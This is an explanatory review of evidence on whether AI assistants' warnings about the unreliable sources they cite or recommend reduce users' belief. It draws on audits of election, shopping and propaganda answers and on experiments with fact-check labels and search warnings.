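# Do Caveats Work When AI Assistants Recommend Unreliable Sources?

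## What is a caveat on a recommended source?

A caveat is a warning about a source, written by an AI assistant in its own answer. AI assistants are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answer questions with or without a web search. Their answers often name websites, articles and other sources, some of which are unreliable.

Suppose a user asks an assistant where to read about turmeric for knee pain. The assistant suggests the websites of a national health service and an arthritis charity, along with a popular natural-health site. It calls the natural-health site readable and thorough, then adds the caveat that the site sells supplements and that some of its claims go further than the evidence. The user may skip the site because of this caveat, or she may read it anyway and buy a supplement.

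### Mentioning, citing, linking, recommending

An assistant mentions a source when it only names it ("some natural-health sites say turmeric rebuilds cartilage"). It cites a source when it presents the source as support for a claim in its answer. It links to a source when it gives the user something to open, and it recommends a source when it says the user should consult or use it. An assistant can do one of these without the others. In the turmeric example, the assistant recommends three sites but cites none, because it makes no claim about turmeric for them to support. It could also link to a site to rebut it, or recommend a book without a link.

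In recorded conversations, AI assistants refer to sources far more often than they give access to them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 assistant answers, each paired with the user's reply, from two public collections of chats. They found language that appeals to research, experts or reports in 31.9% of the answers and a written-out web address in 1.33%. The ratio is about 24 to 1, or nearer 16 to 1 after allowing for false matches from their word-matching method. Part of the gap may exist because the collections did not always preserve the links that users saw.

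A caveat on a recommended source partly takes back what the assistant has just said, because recommending a source means vouching for it. If the assistant only mentions the source, it hasn't vouched for anything, so a warning doesn't conflict with the mention.

### What makes a source unreliable

A source is unreliable if, by a stated standard, its claims are often false or misleading, or it hides who is behind it. Sources commonly fail by publishing false content, concealing a sponsor, having no editorial standards, or being outdated or withdrawn.

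The stated standard matters more than it seems to. Under NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, journalists at the rating company mark each site pass or fail on nine criteria worth a total of 100 points. Avoiding false or egregiously misleading content is worth 22 points and gathering information responsibly is worth 18. Correcting errors and separating news from opinion are worth 12.5 each, while disclosing ownership and labelling advertising are worth 7.5 each. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60, so a site that conceals its owner, advertising, editors and writers but passes everything else still scores 75 and counts as "Generally Credible". For someone reading about turmeric, a concealed link to a supplement seller could easily be the fault that matters most, but a list built on NewsGuard's cut-off would not flag that site.

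Ratings of whole sites also miss withdrawn material, because a good journal can retract a bad paper. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 articles, 30 times each. Journals had retracted or formally questioned some of the articles, and critics had flagged others online. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned the problem. (How often newer assistants notice and warn is a separate matter.)

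Users cannot easily tell from an answer whether its sources are reliable. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined a government-funded service built to answer questions about the EU before a referendum. Expert reviewers flagged at least one source in over a third of the answers that drew on web search, and answers that read smoothly and stayed on topic still relied on sources the reviewers rejected. The reviewers flagged irrelevant sources as well as untrustworthy ones, so the share of answers with an unreliable source was probably smaller.

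### Five possible responses

An assistant that has found the natural-health site can do one of five things with it:

- Leave it out, and name only the health service and the charity.
- Replace it with a better source that meets the same need, such as a readable guide from a hospital.
- Show it silently, by mentioning, citing or linking it with no comment on its quality.
- Show it with a caveat, without advising the user to read it.
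- Recommend it with a caveat, as in the example.

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, bears indirectly on this choice. It calls for evidence-based information from "reliable sources" on factual questions, which favours leaving the site out or replacing it. It also treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as "lying by omission". Applied to sources, that rule makes it hard to defend saying nothing about a problem the assistant has recognised. It can also count against leaving a site out, for instance when the user wants to know what natural-health sites are telling people.

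A study that compares an answer with a caveat to the same answer without one tests only whether adding the caveat is better than leaving it out. The caveat could be better than nothing and still work less well than naming a better site.

### How a caveat differs from a platform's label

Most research on warnings about information concerns marks that a platform applies. A fact-check label marks one post or headline as disputed by fact-checkers. A source rating is a score or badge for a whole outlet or website. A general warning tells people that some of the material may be unreliable, without saying which. ChatGPT's standing notice asking users to check important facts is a general warning. OpenAI describes it as independent of the model's responses, so it stays the same whether the answer points to a health service or a supplement shop.

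When a platform attaches a fact-check label, one person has posted the claim and other people have disputed it. An assistant that adds a caveat fills all of these roles itself. Biswas and Lin point out that one assistant may generate a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence. In the turmeric answer, the assistant also recommends the site and warns against it. Users might take the warning more seriously because it comes from the same assistant that recommends the site, or they might conclude that a site worth recommending can't be that bad.

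The wording of an assistant's caveats also varies. NewsGuard gives every site that scores between 40 and 59 the same phrase, "Proceed with Caution", and the same one-sentence explanation. An assistant may write that a site "sells supplements" in one answer, write that it "may have a particular perspective" in the next, and give no caveat in a third. A platform can measure its coverage (the share of unreliable sources that receive a warning) and count its false alarms (warnings on reliable sources). An assistant's coverage and false alarms can both change between two answers about the same site.

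Research on product warnings gives some idea of what a caveat should contain. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists four parts: a signal word to attract attention, a description of the hazard, the consequences, and an instruction for avoiding it. The turmeric caveat describes the hazard, but it has no signal word, doesn't mention that the user might waste money or put off treatment, and doesn't advise checking doses against the health service's page. Varied wording may still help, because people notice a warning less the more often they see it, and rotating the warnings on alcohol labels increased knowledge of the hazards. All this research is on bottles, signs and machinery, so we can only guess how much of it applies to a sentence inside a paragraph.

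A user may also never open the source. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page carried an AI summary, users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Pew matched clicks against at most three cited links per summary. People describe themselves as clicking more often. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% in those markets use chatbots for news, so this is a little under half of the users. The two figures cover different products, and one counts visits while the other counts people describing their habits. Even so, the logged clicks deserve more weight than the self-reports.

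Wogalter and colleagues report that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space. A user who opens the natural-health site encounters the hazard one click after the caveat. But if few people open the source, the hazard for most users is whatever the assistant has already repeated from the site, and a remark about the site's commercial interests may not lead them to doubt those claims.

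A third of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask chatbots to judge how reliable a news source is. Users pay attention to a warning that answers their question, but they may overlook a caveat they didn't ask for.

### From warning to outcome

Between the assistant's warning and any benefit to the user lie several steps, and researchers can measure each of them.

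| Step | What a researcher can record |
| --- | --- |
| Caveat noticed | Whether the user remembers it afterwards |
| Caveat understood | Whether she can explain what is wrong with the site |
| Link opened | Logged clicks |
| Claim believed | Her rating of how true the claim is |
| Claim acted on | A purchase, a decision, or a stated intention |
| Claim shared | A repost, or stated willingness to repost |

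The sequence resembles the model that Wogalter and colleagues use for product warnings, which runs from the source and channel of the message through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour. The order is looser for assistants, because a user can believe a claim without opening the link, or share a link without reading it.

A caveat can fail to reach, inform or persuade a user, and these losses multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of users notice a caveat, 80% of those understand it, and 25% of those who understand it drop a false belief they would otherwise have held. The caveat then changes the minds of 12% of users, but the figure would be 20% in an experiment that made everyone read it. Product-warning research has a related weakness, since many studies measure recall or stated intentions because measuring behaviour is often too costly or risky.

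Different measures can even move in opposite directions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with answers from a fictitious assistant. The answers varied in whether they were correct, had clickable sources and had explanations. The researchers recorded clicks, accuracy, confidence and agreement with the assistant. Agreement was their main measure of reliance, which means acting on an answer or adopting it as one's own. When the assistant was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources lowered agreement from 78.2% to 68.2% but raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Participants were rating confidence in their own final answer, so some of that rise may be well-founded confidence among people who had rejected the assistant's answer. Of the 308 participants, 189 never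 clicked a source.

### Reading the experiments' numbers

To measure a caveat's effect, researchers need two groups that differ only in whether they saw it. They can create these groups by randomly assigning users to get an answer with the caveat or the same answer without it. Comparing users who happened to see caveats with users who did not would be misleading, because caveats probably appear more often on disputed topics, and people who ask about those topics may already hold unusual beliefs. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned an assistant's caveat on a named unreliable source. The available evidence is about labels, ratings, links and expressions of doubt, so conclusions about caveats have to be inferred from it.

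Researchers report changes in absolute or relative terms. If belief in a false claim falls from 40% to 30%, the absolute change is 10 percentage points and the relative change is 25%. Kim and colleagues also found a 10-point fall in agreement, but from a higher starting level, so the relative fall was only about 13%. Agreement started high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

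A fall in false belief can also hide a loss. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that a study using only false items cannot tell better judgement from blanket distrust. They recommend measuring discernment:

discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items

Suppose that without caveats people believe 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so their discernment, the difference between the two, is 20 points. If caveats lower these figures to 50% and 30%, discernment is still 20 points and people have only become more suspicious of everything. If caveats lower them to 58% and 30% instead, discernment rises to 28 points. A study of false claims alone would show the same 10-point improvement in both cases. If every false claim in the study carried a warning, it would also miss the implied truth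 effect, in which people believe unmarked false claims more because other claims carry warnings. Researchers call any effect of warnings on unmarked claims spillover.

Discernment includes a value judgement. As Guay and colleagues acknowledge, the simple subtraction treats believing one false item as exactly as harmful as believing one true item is beneficial, and true content is far more common than false. If a user sees 90 true claims for every 10 false ones, the caveats in the better of the two results above would prevent one false belief and 1.8 true ones per 100 claims.

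## Do assistants recognise unreliable sources and say so?

AI assistants seldom warn users about the unreliable sources they cite. Two audits from autumn 2026 counted the warnings. In one, 81 answers cited a partisan site posing as local news, and only one told the user that the site was partisan. In the other, 9% of the answers that showed a risky online shop advised the user to avoid it.

To warn a user, an assistant has to recognise the problem and then mention it. Its coverage is therefore a product:

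coverage = share of unreliable sources recognised × share of recognised sources that get a caveat

Coverage of 9% could mean that the assistant recognises 9% of risky shops and always says so, or that it recognises all of them but mentions the risk about one time in eleven. Better information about websites would help an assistant that can't recognise the shops, while one that recognises them but doesn't mention the risk needs different training or instructions. An assistant can also fail by warning about a source that doesn't deserve it. The audits mostly measure coverage, so the causes have to be inferred from other evidence.

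### Partisan sites posing as local news

In an election audit published in *Politico Magazine* on 25 September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts gave seven assistants election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, even if other links followed.

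These sites count as unreliable because they obscure who is behind them, whether or not their articles are accurate. Seeing a site's name doesn't help the user much. The Alaska Independent sounds like a newspaper, but an organisation called American Independent Media is behind it. The Juneau Independent, an unrelated local outlet, reported this seven weeks before the audit appeared, so an assistant with web search could probably have found it.

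ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. If each assistant received the same 24 prompts, a single answer changes its rate by about four percentage points, so small gaps between assistants mean little. The prompts were also designed to involve the twelve sites, so a voter asking ordinary questions would probably encounter them less often. Neither point explains why only one answer in 81 disclosed that the sites were partisan.

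NewsGuard has a stake in the result because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But reporters who don't sell ratings have seen similar citations. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that ChatGPT cited a network of such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The citations appeared in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. ChatGPT linked to the Beacon when it listed McCann first among candidates who care about affordability.

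Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap may come from supply rather than political lean in the assistants. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests of the Ballot Brief, a site that one right-wing man built with AI to influence chatbots' election answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude initially relied on nonprofit voter guides but was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief by the second round of tests.

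### Risky online shops

*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes a shopping test that Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, ran in September 2026. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to find the online shops of 151 brands, who else sells their products, and which regional sites they have. It collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Podqi classed a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, sold suspected counterfeits, or had an abandoned domain that fraudsters could take over.

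About 9% of the answers contained a risky site. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on The Verge's report of the test, gives the same rates. It adds that, of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. In one answer, Perplexity called an unconnected site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for the goods.

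ChatGPT seems to have given most of the warnings. It warned in 24% of its own answers that contained a risky site. If Podqi questioned the three assistants equally often, ChatGPT gave about 43 of the roughly 55 warnings, which leaves Gemini and Perplexity warning in only about 3% of their risky answers. (Rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 1% to 4%.)

Podqi benefits commercially when brands worry about fake shops. Its definition of risk is also broad, because it includes abandoned domains, which harm nobody until someone takes them over. The results date quickly too, as the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between the two September rounds.

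Neither audit credits an assistant for leaving a source out. If Gemini recognises a fake shop and leaves it out, the answer isn't counted as risky. Gemini's 4% might reflect good recognition, or a search index that contains fewer fake shops. The share of risky answers with a warning is therefore a poor measure of how many fake shops an assistant can recognise.

### Why assistants did better on foreign propaganda

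NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* provides the main evidence in the assistants' favour. It describes an experiment that NPR and NewsGuard ran in mid-July 2026, using 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"), and put all 30 to six assistants with web access. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate answer or a challenge to the false premise, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at some point, and reached the right conclusion.

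On average the assistants debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six assistants corrected the premise. False stories went unchallenged more often on the first page of search results than in the assistants' answers.

Assistants sometimes assessed a source without being asked to. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. This is a good caveat because the user learns where the figure comes from and why to doubt it. NPR gives examples of such assessments but no count, so we don't know how often assistants make them.

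The propaganda test was easier than the election and shopping audits in at least two ways. First, NewsGuard had already fact-checked every false story, so a web search could turn up a correction, and an assistant could pass by repeating it without judging any source. Fact-checkers have nothing to correct when a partisan site publishes accurate but one-sided articles. Second, the propaganda questions were about the disputed claim itself, whereas a voter asking about affordability or a shopper asking about trainers hasn't asked who runs a website, so the assistant has to bring it up.

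Assistants may also do worse on newer or subtler falsehoods. In late October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a newly released, Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Morgan Wack, a researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

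*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six assistants on questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting. Models that scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions scored between 19% and 70% when the researchers added a subtle false detail to the question. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A false claim about a bombed monastery that fact-checkers have already corrected is much easier to catch.

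### How often assistants cite unreliable sources

How often assistants need to give a caveat depends heavily on the standard for an unreliable source and on what the researcher counts. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) took 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on health, climate, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local issues. They presented each claim to the assistants both as a sceptic who wanted to check it and as a believer who wanted it confirmed. They then looked up the sites the assistants cited, mostly on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets.

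Non-credible sites made up 2.3% of GPT-4o's rated citations, 2.0% of GPT-5's, 1.1% of Qwen Chat's and 0.7% of Perplexity's. GPT-4o may give slightly worse sources to credulous users. Its share rose from 1.8% for the sceptic to 2.7% for the believer, but the margins of error overlap. The other assistants' shares barely changed.

These shares look tiny because the researchers divided by the number of citations. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. For a user, the share of conversations is the more relevant number. (Some of those citations may have served to rebut the site, since the study did not record how the answer presented it.)

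The think tank FDD (2026) found a far higher figure. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts, and 57% of the responses cited what it classes as state-aligned propaganda. The figure is higher partly because FDD counted responses instead of citations. Its category also includes Al Jazeera, Turkey's Anadolu Agency and Russia's Pravda, and many readers would not want the same caveat on all three.

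Some audits judge the kind of source instead of its reputation. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from ten models to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It scored 761,495 citations on two main points: whether the type of source suited the subject, and whether the answer represented the source faithfully. A personal blog, for example, might be suitable for cooking but not for medicine. It rated 27.1% of the citations unsuitable. For most models, the rate was nearly twice as high in fields such as medicine, law and finance as elsewhere. The answer distorted the source in 30.6% of the citations.

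Assistants that cited fewer unsuitable sources tended to misrepresent their sources more often. GPT-5 drew 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable sources but misrepresented the source in 42.3%, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. A caveat about a website wouldn't help a user when the site is reliable but the assistant has invented what it contains.

In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-generated pages among the citations in answers to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. An AI-text detector flagged about 16% of the pages whose text they could retrieve. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of a sample of articles from sites that reporters had identified as AI-generated. An AI-written page isn't necessarily unreliable, so these figures measure possible risk.

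No assistant comes out best in all of the audits that compared popular products:

| Assistant | Answers citing a partisan local-news lookalike (Novaknown) | Answers showing a risky shop (Landymore) | Cited pages flagged as AI-generated (Allaham and Diakopoulos) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 8% | 7.3% |
| Copilot | 54.2% | not tested | 27.8% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 15% | 9.4% |
| Claude | 50.0% | not tested | not tested |
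| Gemini | 41.7% | 4% | 14.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok | 29.2% | not tested | not tested |

ChatGPT had the worst rate for partisan sites and the best for AI-generated pages, so an assistant that avoids one kind of unreliable source may not avoid another. Broader scores don't separate these kinds. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a study by Forum AI, four assistants' answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. That figure combines all three problems, so we can't tell from it how many answers had a bad source.

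### Sources the assistant fails to recognise

New and obscure sites are probably the hardest to recognise, because there is little information about their reputation for a model to learn or a search to find. The Alaska Independent registered its website less than four months before NewsGuard published its audit. In Podqi's test, risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. Digital marketing agency Fractl tested a company it had made up, and models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026).

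Obscure sites make up much of what assistants cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the 25 most-cited domains accounted for only 23.8% of citations and 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Of the remaining domains, 59.1% appeared just once. A list of known bad outlets would miss most of these sites, and some audits do too. Vykopal and colleagues left unrated domains out of their percentages, so a newly created propaganda site might not count at all.

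Assistants make a different kind of error when they mistake a lookalike site for the real one. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in a 2025 NewsGuard audit, models sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites that imitated them. The assistant then applies its opinion of the real newspaper, which may be sound, to the wrong site.

Part of the problem lies in the search, before the model writes anything. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of errors to retrieval, where the assistant found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it found the right source, it usually extracted the right answer. Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality to differences between providers, and they suspect these differences come more from the search systems than from the models. If that is right, a more capable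 model will still choose from a poor set of pages unless the provider also improves the search.

### Problems the assistant could notice but doesn't mention

The audits record only the assistant's answer, so it is hard to prove that the assistant recognised a problem and did not mention it. Researchers could ask the assistant afterwards to rate each site it cited, but the question itself might prompt suspicion or a new search that was not part of the original answer.

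Assistants may be able to judge sources better than their answers suggest. Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, to sort the cited pages by type and purpose, among other tasks. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even a weak model can tell an official institution from a personal blog when asked. Judging reliability is harder, however, and the Kalamazoo Beacon would probably pass as a news site.

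Assistants also seem to handle sources better when they put more effort into an answer. GPT-5 switched on its slower "thinking mode" in 58 of the 600 conversations that Vykopal and colleagues held with it. In those conversations, 0.4% of citations were non-credible, compared with 2.2% in the rest. GPT-5 switched the mode on automatically, so the conversations may have differed in other ways. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that assistants usually give a better response when the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. If so, some failures come from not checking rather than from a lack of ability.

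Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when sources "carry a particular viewpoint". But in NewsGuard's election audit, half of Claude's answers cited a partisan site, and at most one of those answers disclosed that the site was partisan. Claude may not have recognised the sites, or it may have recognised them but judged their ownership irrelevant to the question.

An assistant's caveat can also come too late. NPR's researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI repeated the claim, attributing it to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, and did not add until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Wack thought such a caveat was better than none but doubted that it excused an answer that had already repeated the disinformation several times.

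### Warnings on the wrong source

The caveat in Meta AI's answer also cast doubt on the wrong source. *Le Point* had never published the story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. A user who took the caveat seriously might have trusted *Le Point* less, without learning about the sites that had spread the fake.

Whether a warning is a false alarm can depend on whose standard applies. An assistant that followed FDD's classification would call Al Jazeera state-aligned propaganda, which a user who considers it a normal news organisation would see as a mistake. Political skew is hard to separate from accuracy for a similar reason. Vykopal and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yang of more than 65,000 assistant responses, in which left-leaning and centrist sources often had higher reliability ratings. An assistant that relied on such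 ratings would put more caveats on right-leaning sources. Users on the right might call that bias, and the ratings alone could not show whether those users were correct.

None of these audits gives a false-alarm rate. In NewsGuard's election audit and Podqi's test, the auditors looked for sites they already considered bad, so they had no reason to count caveats on good ones. An assistant could therefore score perfectly on disclosure by warning about every source it cites.

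False alarms matter more when most sources are sound. For example, 90 of 1,000 shopping answers might show a risky shop, as in Podqi's test. If a cautious assistant warned in 90% of those answers and 10% of the others (invented rates), it would give 81 correct warnings and 91 false ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

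## Do fact-check labels lower belief in the item they mark?

Fact-check labels lower belief in the items they mark. In a large set of US experiments, they cut belief in false headlines by about a quarter. They also lowered belief among people who distrust fact-checkers, though by less. These experiments are among the closest evidence on what happens when an assistant recognises an unreliable source and says so.

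### How far belief falls

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. Participants judged a mix of true and false news posts and were randomly assigned to see either no labels or labels on most of the false posts. The labels lowered belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%.

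Ten of the experiments asked people how accurate the headlines were, and eleven asked how likely they would be to share them, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Each person reviewed 12 to 36 headlines. Sixteen of the experiments ran across eight recruitment platforms, so the result probably doesn't depend on one unusual group of survey-takers.

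Both figures are relative, so if 40% of people would believe a headline without a label, about 29% would still believe it with one. The sharing figure is based on what people said they would share in a survey, where sharing has no consequences.

In the experiments, most of the false posts had labels, but in Podqi's shopping test only 9% of the answers that showed a risky site included a warning. If caveats worked as well as labels but appeared at that 9% rate, they would reduce belief in false claims by about 2.5% overall.

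Other studies found effects of widely varying sizes. *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, pooled 18 studies of labels. The average effect was 0.72 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but individual results ranged from 0.09 to 2.88. The average was 0.35 for political misinformation and 0.22 for text with a warning sign. These smaller averages are the better guide because the results behind them vary much less.

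Zhang, a communication researcher at the University of Iowa, tested two kinds of Twitter label on a false post about immigration and found no direct effect on the post's credibility or on people's intention to share it.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) reserves "debunking" for falsifying a misconception, not merely reducing belief in it. By that standard, a label that leaves nearly three-quarters of the belief in place has done little debunking. But a partial effect can still be useful, because a user who is less sure about a supplement may decide not to buy it.

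### People who distrust fact-checkers

Martel and Rand found that labels lowered belief in false headlines by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% among the participants who most distrusted fact-checkers. They measured trust with eight survey questions, which they first tested on 1,000 people. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and the gap was wider among people who knew more about news and reasoned more analytically.

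The evidence that trust changes the effect of labels is stronger for belief than for sharing. An earlier version of the analysis, in a master's thesis by Martel (2023), found that trust changed how much labels lowered belief, but found no evidence that it changed their effect on sharing.

Why would a label influence someone who distrusts the people behind it? The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists several possibilities:

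- A person can accept that one headline is false and still think fact-checkers choose their targets unfairly.
- Some professed distrust may be a way of signalling loyalty to a party.
- People may worry about looking foolish if they endorse something that carries a warning.
- The label may simply prompt them to look harder at the headline.

These explanations lead to different predictions for assistants. If labels work by prompting people to look again, a caveat could help even a user who thinks little of the assistant's judgement. If they work because people fear for their reputation, a caveat should do less, since conversations with an assistant are usually private. Survey participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, which would exaggerate the effect of labels on every measure.

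### Wording, reasons and who gives the warning

In their review *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) conclude that the size of the effect depends on how a platform implements its labels and on the content it labels. Martel's thesis adds a third factor, the characteristics of the reader.

Fact-check labels lower belief more when their wording is direct. "Rated false" lowers a headline's perceived accuracy more than "Disputed" does, perhaps because a disputed headline could still be right. Twitter eventually replaced "disputed" with labels such as "misleading", saying that people needed more context. An assistant's remark that a site "may have a particular perspective" is vaguer than any of these labels.

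Giving a reason also helps. *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning* reports Kirchner and Reuter's finding that a label lowered a post's perceived accuracy more when it explained why the post was disinformation. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) summarises a study in which people, whatever their politics, judged notes that supply context more trustworthy than bare flags such as "Checked by fact-checkers". Assistants have an advantage because they can write a specific reason for each source, while a platform often has room for only a few words.

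The evidence on who should give the warning is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites a 2020 study by Yaqub and colleagues in which fact-checkers' labels were generally the best at deterring sharing. In its own experiment, labels attributed to fact-checkers, the platform, other users and AI all lowered trust in false posts. The AI label did modestly better than the rest, particularly among people with little trust in news organisations. This is encouraging for assistants, but the AI in that experiment was judging someone else's post, which it had not recommended.

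### Warnings that interrupt and warnings beside the text

A warning has no effect if people overlook it. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, compared two designs based on Google's security warnings. An adjacent warning, with a red icon and bold text, appeared beside a search result. An interrupting warning filled the screen after the user clicked the result, and the user had to dismiss it to continue.

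Forty students looked up simple facts on Google, such as the party of Taiwan's premier. The researchers named two websites that had the answer and told the students to start with one but switch if they liked. Each student did two searches in which the starting site carried a warning. Half the students saw adjacent warnings and half saw interrupting ones.

| Outcome | Adjacent warning | Interrupting warning |
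| --- | --- | --- |
| Continued to the flagged page | 33 of 40 searches | 18 of 40 searches |
| Visited the other source | 11 of 40 searches | 23 of 40 searches |
| Understood that the warning was about disinformation | 7 of 20 students | 12 of 20 students |

Adjacent warnings failed mainly because people didn't notice or understand them. Thirteen of the 20 students in that group did not realise that they had seen a disinformation warning, and all 13 continued to the flagged page both times. The seven who did realise avoided the page in 7 of their 14 searches, close to the rate for interrupting warnings, where students turned back in 22 of 40 searches. The numbers are tiny, and students who read warnings may be more cautious anyway, but the results suggest that an adjacent warning can work about as well as an interrupting one if the user reads and understands it.

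A caveat in an assistant's answer is a kind of adjacent warning. It has no icon and doesn't force the user to stop, but it is part of the text she asked for, so she may be more likely to read it than a notice beside a search result. We can't tell from Kaiser and colleagues' results which of these differences matters more.

False alarms may also affect whether people heed a warning. Seven of the students said they distrusted the warnings because they had previously encountered mistaken browser warnings or site blockers that blocked too much, for example at school.

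### Informing people or slowing them down

Kaiser and colleagues then ran a larger test with 238 online workers and eight interrupting warnings. Participants searched for facts about local political scandals in a simulated search engine. They visited a second source in 86% of the searches with a warning, compared with 19% of those without one.

The warnings' effect did not seem to depend on how well they told people what was wrong with the site. The researchers asked participants what each warning meant and scored their understanding from −2 to 2. The least informative warning, a skull with the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous," scored −1.94 among liberal participants. The most informative one, which said that the site contained misleading or false information and suggested looking elsewhere, scored 1.41. Liberals visited another source 85% of the time after the first warning and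 87% after the second. Conservatives showed no significant difference either, and warnings that frightened people more did not change their behaviour more.

Kaiser and colleagues suspect that the extra effort accounted for most of the warnings' effect. Dismissing a warning takes a click and a decision, while going back to another result is easy. In the student experiment, some participants said they would rather choose another source than deal with the warning.

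This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the second experiment did not vary the amount of effort. Liberals saw the most informative warning only 39 times, so the test could have missed a difference of about ten percentage points. More than 80% of people already looked elsewhere, so a clearer explanation had little room to raise that share.

The students' answers seem to support the idea that the warnings worked by informing them rather than by interrupting them. They visited another source in 21 of the 38 searches where they had understood the warning, and in 13 of the 42 where they hadn't. But 24 of those 38 searches involved an interrupting warning, so the effect of understanding is hard to separate from the effect of interruption.

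The pages behind the warnings were real news articles, which the researchers chose partly because participants were unlikely to know the outlets. People therefore turned away from ordinary news sites just because of a warning. If a warning deters people equally from good and bad sources, its usefulness depends on how accurately it is applied. The experiments did not measure whether participants' beliefs became more accurate.

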